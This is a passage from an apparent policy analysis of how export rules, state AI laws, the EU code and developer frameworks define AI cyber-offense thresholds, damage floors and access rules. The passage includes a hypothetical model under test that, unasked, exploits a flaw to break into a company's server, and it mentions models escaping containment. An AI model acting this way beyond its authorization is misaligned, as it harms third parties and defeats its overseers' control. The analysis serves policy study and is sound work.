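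Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that attackers could get around all of a model's safeguards, and they did not model how defenders would respond. In the example above, the defenders' response accounted for the difference between $600 million and $150 million. The researchers left it out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a few months after a model's release, but it is less likely over several years.

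The benchmarks also limit the results. The risk models include estimates for an AI that solves even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. Four months after the paper came out, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it. A stronger AI will get the same Cybench score, so that score cannot raise the risk estimate any further. An expert who has seen an AI's full test record might do better by estimating the yearly damage directly.

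Direct estimates, however, don't show why experts disagree. If one expert answers "$600 million" and another "$60 million", writing down the separate factors may show that they agree on the chance of success and differ only on the number of gangs. Models that separate these factors are therefore useful for finding the weakest assumption, even while their totals are too uncertain to base a release decision on.

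### Evidence from recorded misuse

Records of real misuse can show what attackers try to do with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had collected. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries appear in the records of Gemini use. People asked models to research published vulnerabilities, add encryption to malware, write more persuasive fraudulent emails and automate the theft of data from hacked Gmail accounts. Most of these requests were for help doing familiar work faster.

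Developers' records of misuse count attempts, so they do not show how many attacks succeeded or whether the attacker needed AI. A criminal who asks a model for a script may have already written similar ones without help. The records also include only the misuse that developers detect on their own services. They miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, and they probably underrepresent careful attackers.

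Misuse records are therefore better for choosing scenarios than for measuring uplift. They could become more useful if researchers could link them to attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and security analysts build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. Such a database might show, for example, whether exploits for newly announced flaws appear sooner after a more capable model comes out. Defenders' behavior would also be changing over the same period, which would make it harder to attribute any difference to the model.

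### How far the estimates differ

The chance of success is the easiest quantity to study, because researchers can at least imitate an attack in a laboratory. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are much less certain, because attackers seldom describe their failures and victims often hide their losses to protect their reputations. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the human experts disagreed far more about quantities like these than about probabilities. Their disagreement about the number of attackers and the damage grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so those estimates were weakest for the most capable models.

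The simulated experts showed the same split on the one scenario that both groups estimated. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies the factors together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

In the example, the model added $500 million a year in harm if only attackers used it and $50 million if both sides did. A tenfold disagreement between two groups of estimators is therefore as large as the effect of defenders using the model too. A regulator with a limit of $350 million could approve or block the same model depending on which group it asked.

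Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost about $30 million and one costs $2 billion. The average is still $50 million, so the expected losses don't change, but the $2 billion attack passes the $1 billion floor for a single incident. An attack that large would happen about every 50 years without the model, every 8 years if only attackers had it, and every 33 years if both sides had it. A regulator would need to know about that one attack in a hundred to tell these cases apart, and at two successful attacks a year, it would take 50 years of records to expect to see even one.

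## How well each definition separates offense from defense

Even a good estimate of expected losses cannot show whether a particular exploit will lead to a repair or a ransomware attack. We can see how the main definitions handle that difference by keeping the exploit the same and changing only who uses it and how.

Suppose a model can write a working exploit for a flaw in a remote-access program that many hospitals use. It does so in four situations:

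- The program's maintainer asks for the exploit, runs it on her own machine to prove that the flaw matters, and then fixes the flaw.
- A hospital chain hires a security tester, who uses the exploit to break into the chain's network with written permission.
- Criminals get the exploit from the model and use it against forty hospitals that have not installed the fix. They direct every step themselves. Six patients die, and the damage is $550 million, or $220 million without lost revenue.
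- A developer is testing the model in a closed network. Without being asked, the model uses the exploit to break into a software company's server, which costs the company $40,000.

### One exploit, four situations

In the table, "yes" means the situation falls within the definition or, for OpenAI's thresholds, counts toward them. "Evidence only" means the situation falls outside the definition, but the developer would still learn something from it about the model's risk.

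| Definition | Maintainer | Hired tester | Criminals | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar "intrusion software" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use without authorization (US export rule, order 14409) | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| SB 1047 | No | No | Perhaps | No, but perhaps reportable |
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | No | No | No | No |
| EU code, cyber offence | Evidence only | Evidence only | Yes | Loss of control instead |
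| OpenAI, High and Critical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level | Evidence only | Evidence only | Only if severe | Evidence only |
| Meta, 2026 | Evidence only | Evidence only | Only if catastrophic | Evidence only |

The Wassenaar definition covers all four situations because the exploit defeats a computer's protections no matter who runs it. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argued that judging a technology by its technical properties alone fails for software, while recognizing the appeal of not having to judge intent. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement groups the controls under surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools, but the definition doesn't mention that purpose.

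The export controls are narrower than the definition because they apply only to tools specially designed to make or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model is probably not "specially designed" for that, so the controls would not cover it even though its output fits the definition. A model built for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, would be harder to classify.

OpenAI's thresholds also give the same result in all four situations, since each demonstrates the same ability. One exploit would not be enough to reach High or Critical, but it counts as much when a maintainer runs it as when a criminal does. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explained High partly as meaningful help with stealthy intrusions "aimed at real-world effects". Those words would exclude the maintainer, but they do not appear in the framework.

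None of these cases meets the definitions in the three state laws, so here the laws separate attack from defense no better than the Wassenaar definition does. They exclude the hospital attack because people directed it, and the model's break-in because it caused too little damage. They would separate attack from defense only if an unsupervised attack did far more damage.

SB 1047 comes closer. Whether it covers the hospital attack depends on whether lost revenue counts as damage and whether an exploit amounts to "precise instructions". The California Legislature's final text would also have required developers to report "safety incidents", including a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The break-in could have qualified even though nobody was hurt.

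The EU code covers the hospital attack because the model lowered the barriers for malicious actors. The code treats a model that escapes its test as a separate risk, loss of control. Under Google DeepMind's level, $550 million of damage is probably too little to count as severe. Meta's harm-based definition likewise requires a catastrophe, but the tests that apply it are based on function. The maintainer's exploit is close to the kind of demonstration that earns a model a High rating in those tests.

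Two policies are missing from the table. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, and the federal government keeps its own threshold secret.

### What the separating words cost

Damage is the simplest way to tell the maintainer from the criminals, because she causes none. But a developer can only forecast damage before release, and damage is an imperfect sign of an attack. An authorized tester can crash a hospital server by accident, and a spy can copy files for a year without breaking anything.

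The EU code's phrase "malicious actors" is closer to what most people mean by offense, but researchers can't run trials on such actors. They measure how much further volunteers get with the model than without it, and a defender would benefit from the same improvement. The word "malicious" may influence which tasks researchers choose, but it doesn't affect the score.

SB 1047 and SB 53 cover some acts by models only if the act would be a crime had a person done it. This condition avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. It would suit the model under test well, because a person who knowingly broke into the software company's server would have committed a crime, but SB 53 does not apply it to cyberattacks. Testers can look for criminal behavior by placing forbidden targets within a model's reach, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can try only a few kinds of target.

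Permission is the best way to distinguish the hired tester from the criminals, and an investigator can check it by asking for the contract. It works less well for exploit development, because permission applies to a particular system, while an exploit can work on every unpatched copy of a program. A criminal can install the remote-access program on his own computer and use the model to develop the exploit there without trespassing on anyone's system. He doesn't need the hospitals' permission until he attacks them, after the exploit is written.

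Defenders also sometimes act without computer owners' permission. In a botnet takedown, they disable a network of infected computers, sometimes by sending commands to machines without their owners' knowledge. A simple rule against unauthorized access would restrict this work, but Grooten (2017) reported in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* that the revised Wassenaar controls would not restrict it.

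Human oversight has little to do with whether someone is attacking or defending. The criminals supervised their attack closely, while a hospital might let an agent patch its servers overnight with nobody watching. Oversight is easier to test, though, since researchers can give a model a goal and leave it alone.

The most demanding criterion compares a model with defenders. Meta used it in 2025 when it asked whether a model could exploit flaws before defenders found and patched them. Testers have to measure both attack and defense to apply it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes one way to do this, using contests in which AI agents attack opponents while defending identical systems. Neither attack nor defense had a significant advantage once a successful defense meant patching a flaw without taking the service down, or when it also meant keeping the opponent out.

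That result counts against the view that AI inherently favors attackers, but it also shows that whether AI favors them depends heavily on what counts as a successful defense. The contests, like Meta's definition, also leave out the time users take to install a patch.

### Severity floors and actual losses

SB 1047 set its minimum damage at $500 million and SB 53 set it at $1 billion, while OpenAI uses a threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars to choose which risks it tracks. The table compares these thresholds with estimates of actual losses, using $200 billion for OpenAI because it is the lowest figure that fits its wording.

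| Loss | Estimate | Highest floor reached |
|---|---|---|
| Median incident at a US organization | $56,000 to $1.7 million | None |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion for the parent company | $1 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | $1 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $38 billion | $1 billion |
| All malicious cyber activity in the US, 2016 | $57 billion to $109 billion | $1 billion, but not in one incident |

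The figures for NotPetya and the median incident come from *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. NotPetya was malware that Russian military intelligence planted in Ukrainian tax software. It then spread around the world by itself. The Council of Economic Advisers, a group of White House economists, made the estimate for all of 2016.

Change Healthcare handles payments for much of the US health system. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $867 million in business disruption from the year-end earnings report of the parent company, UnitedHealth Group. These figures do not include what hospitals and doctors lost while payments were delayed. UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion, which gives some idea of the strain.

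Even so, the attack might not meet SB 53's threshold, because the law counts "damage to, or loss of, property". A lawyer could argue that much of the $2.2 billion went to investigators and temporary workarounds, and that this spending isn't property damage.

Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected loss estimates for 24 major cyber events since 1998, including WannaCry and MyDoom. In 2025 dollars, 22 reached $1 billion, so the difference between the two California floors would have mattered little for the best-known events. But he included only events of at least $800 million and left out attacks on a single victim, even when the losses were large. His data therefore cannot be used to count attacks that cost between $500 million and $800 million, the range that includes the invented hospital attack.

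A high harm threshold excludes software maintainers and hired security testers, but it also excludes most criminals. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, caused gasoline shortages across the southeastern United States, and the company paid a ransom of $4.4 million. SB 53's cyber clause also requires the model to conduct the attack, not just assist in it. The clause would not apply if Russian officers had asked a model to write NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage, and then released it themselves.

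No event in Johansmeyer's data comes near OpenAI's floor of $200 billion. The largest, the SoBig worm of 2003, cost about $73 billion in 2025 dollars, and all the events of that year together cost a little over $130 billion. Reaching the floor would take twenty attacks the size of NotPetya. Johansmeyer admits that the estimates are weak. Many come from popular articles, and for several of the largest events he relied on a firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. If the firm exaggerated, the real losses were even further below the floor.

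A damage floor higher than any recorded loss can still make sense for a new technology. HSToday mentions a US government review that estimated losses from possible disasters at $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event. Johansmeyer doubts such extreme predictions because they extrapolate so far from so little data. OpenAI does not require the damage to come from one event, so many smaller attacks might also reach the floor. But even if AI had doubled US losses in 2016, the extra damage would have been $109 billion by the highest estimate, little more than half of the $200 billion floor.

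### Leaving the sorting to access rules

These problems matter less if a threshold serves only as a warning. On this view, a developer should first measure what its model can do and consider purpose later, when it decides who may use the model and for what. The maintainer's exploit and the criminals' exploit then count equally toward the threshold, but the developer gives access only to the maintainer.

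A laboratory can measure exploit writing, and a vetting program can learn who a user is and which systems she is responsible for, but neither could easily do both. This is a good argument for a threshold that only requires safeguards. Under OpenAI's access levels for Astra, the same model refuses nearly all requests for demonstration exploits from ordinary users and fulfills most of them for vetted ones.

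*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this approach "differential access", which means shaping access to a model's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It criticizes existing safeguards for focusing on preventing misuse and doing too little to get the tools to defenders. Developers who deny the tools to all defenders create an "offensive overhang", in which organizations become more vulnerable to adversaries who already use similar abilities.

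The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program of early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large US organizations in the program with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the US group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The US firms did not take longer to fix the flaws that people reported.

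Mosk found no sign that disclosing more flaws helped attackers, who read the same announcements. The share of the US group's disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Most of that fall comes from the larger number of disclosed flaws, so it overstates the gain for defenders. If attackers exploit two of a firm's 100 disclosed flaws, and later two of 200, the share halves even though the number of exploited flaws is unchanged.

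The number of exploited flaws is the better measure, and it hardly changed. Both before and after the launch, the group disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk can rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. Early access helped defenders find flaws and did not noticeably help attackers, but it hasn't yet been shown to prevent attacks. A benefit could appear later, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before the program began. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

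The study also shows that some defenders can be left out. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the US group's code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. The shift may have benefited the other companies, but a researcher with the model could presumably have found more flaws.

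Restrictions based on nationality can also exclude defenders. Anthropic's terms exclude a security team at a Chinese hospital, even though it protects patients just as a team in Ohio does. Access that a foreign company or government can revoke is also an unreliable basis for national defense. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while price, infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps its own defenders from using them.

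Even defenders with access to AI tools may not use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that hopeful results about the balance between offense and defense assume that companies will invest in defense. Organizations with old systems and few staff may face better-equipped attackers without being able to adopt the new defenses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to check their quality. This hinders defenders more than attackers, since a faulty AI-written patch could shut down a hospital's ventilators, while a criminal loses little if an exploit crashes.

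An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explains why nobody can yet say which side AI favors overall. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders have a chance to notice each one. In a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. An attacker with the same tools could also have found the flaws that were detected but not patched.

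Vetted access could also improve the measurements. Andrew Lohn suggests in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that penetration testers may be able to use the same or similar AI tools as their adversaries. A hospital could then learn fairly accurately what a criminal with the model could do to its network, but only if the tester can use the ability that makes the model dangerous.

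### When the threshold stops training

The argument for relying on access rules to separate defenders from attackers holds only if there is a model to give people access to. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. During a halt, no vetting program can give software maintainers and hired security testers the improved model, so they go without it just as criminals do.

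How much a halt hurts defenders depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Suppose attackers will have one in 12 weeks. If a developer could give its new model to defenders today, they would have a 12-week head start. An eight-week halt would cut that to four weeks, and a 14-week halt would let attackers get a model first. If attackers can get the ability only by stealing or misusing this developer's model, the halt doesn't shorten the defenders' lead, although they still have to wait for the new tool.

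In August, OpenAI committed to slowing its own model's progress over cyber concerns, which Axios thought might be a first for a leading developer. Astra reached the public within a month, so defenders did not wait long for it. But during the slowdown, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that is right, a long halt would delay defensive tools as well as offensive ones, and the delay would do more harm with each generation of models.

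There are still good reasons to stop training in some cases. Access rules cannot stop a model from attacking on its own initiative, a danger OpenAI recognizes both during development and after release. Stopping also helps protect against theft of the model from a poorly secured laboratory.

Both reasons concern how well the developer can contain and protect the model. A model that writes excellent exploits may be safe to keep training on an isolated, closely monitored system, while a weaker model with an unguarded route to the internet may not be, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A developer whose model is skilled at writing exploits should therefore check its containment, but should stop training only if that check fails. OpenAI's rule can work roughly this way if "safeguards and security controls" means mainly containment, but "halt further development" is much broader.

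SB 1047 included partial protection for defenders who use AI models. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of both training and use, and to take into account that shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure. The second requirement would protect a hospital that already relied on the model for its defense, but not one waiting for a better model still in training.

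### An illustrative clause

A clause could use harm to set the threshold, capability to test for it, and separate rules for access and for training:

A model has a restricted cyber capability if it writes working exploits for at least 5 of 20 serious flaws in fully updated software, with 48 hours for each flaw and no human help after the first instruction. A public testing body selects flaws that vendors have confirmed but nobody has published. It sets the passing number at the level where it estimates that unauthorized use of the model could add $1 billion of damage a year, compared with the tools available at the start of 2022. It counts separate attacks together and publishes its reasoning. The developer must limit the capability to vetted users who have the system owner's permission or who report the flaws they find to those able to fix them. If the developer cannot keep the model inside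 its authorized environment, it must stop training the model until it can, though vetted defenders may keep using earlier versions.

Under the clause, the maintainer qualifies for access because she can fix the flaw herself, and the hired tester qualifies because he has the hospital chain's permission. The criminals don't qualify because they have no permission and don't intend to report the flaw. The model's escape from its test would stop its training until the developer repaired the test environment.

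The main gain is that two laboratories given the same model and the same flaws should reach similar results without estimating how many criminal gangs exist. The testing body makes that estimate once, in public, and has no product to sell. The clause also covers attacks that people direct, and it adds up small losses that a per-incident minimum would miss.

With only 20 flaws, the score would be less exact than it looks. If successes are independent, a model that can exploit 15% of such flaws in general would still reach the threshold of five about 17% of the time, and a model that can exploit 35% would fall short about 12% of the time. A larger test would reduce this error, but the testing body would have to hold more unpatched flaws, which intelligence services would want to steal.

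The estimate behind the passing number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because experts have disagreed widely about such losses. The test also covers only exploits, so a model that is mediocre at writing them but excellent at fraud, or at moving through a network with stolen passwords, would pass unrestricted. The testing body could add tasks for these abilities, but it would have to link each one to the damage figure separately.

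Paragraph 3 depends on users answering honestly, but a criminal can pose as a tester, as the gang in the hospital case did. The developer would therefore have to confirm permission with the system's owner. That takes time, and a hospital may not want an AI company to know about the test. The reporting rule is easier to enforce, because the developer could notify the software's maintainer if the user did not. However, some security firms would object to losing control of their findings.

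The clause would most restrict models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot limit who uses them, so paragraph 3 would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model with the restricted capability. This would keep such models from criminals, and nobody could take the models back from them after publication. It would also keep them from volunteer maintainers who cannot pay for a commercial model or get through a vetting process.
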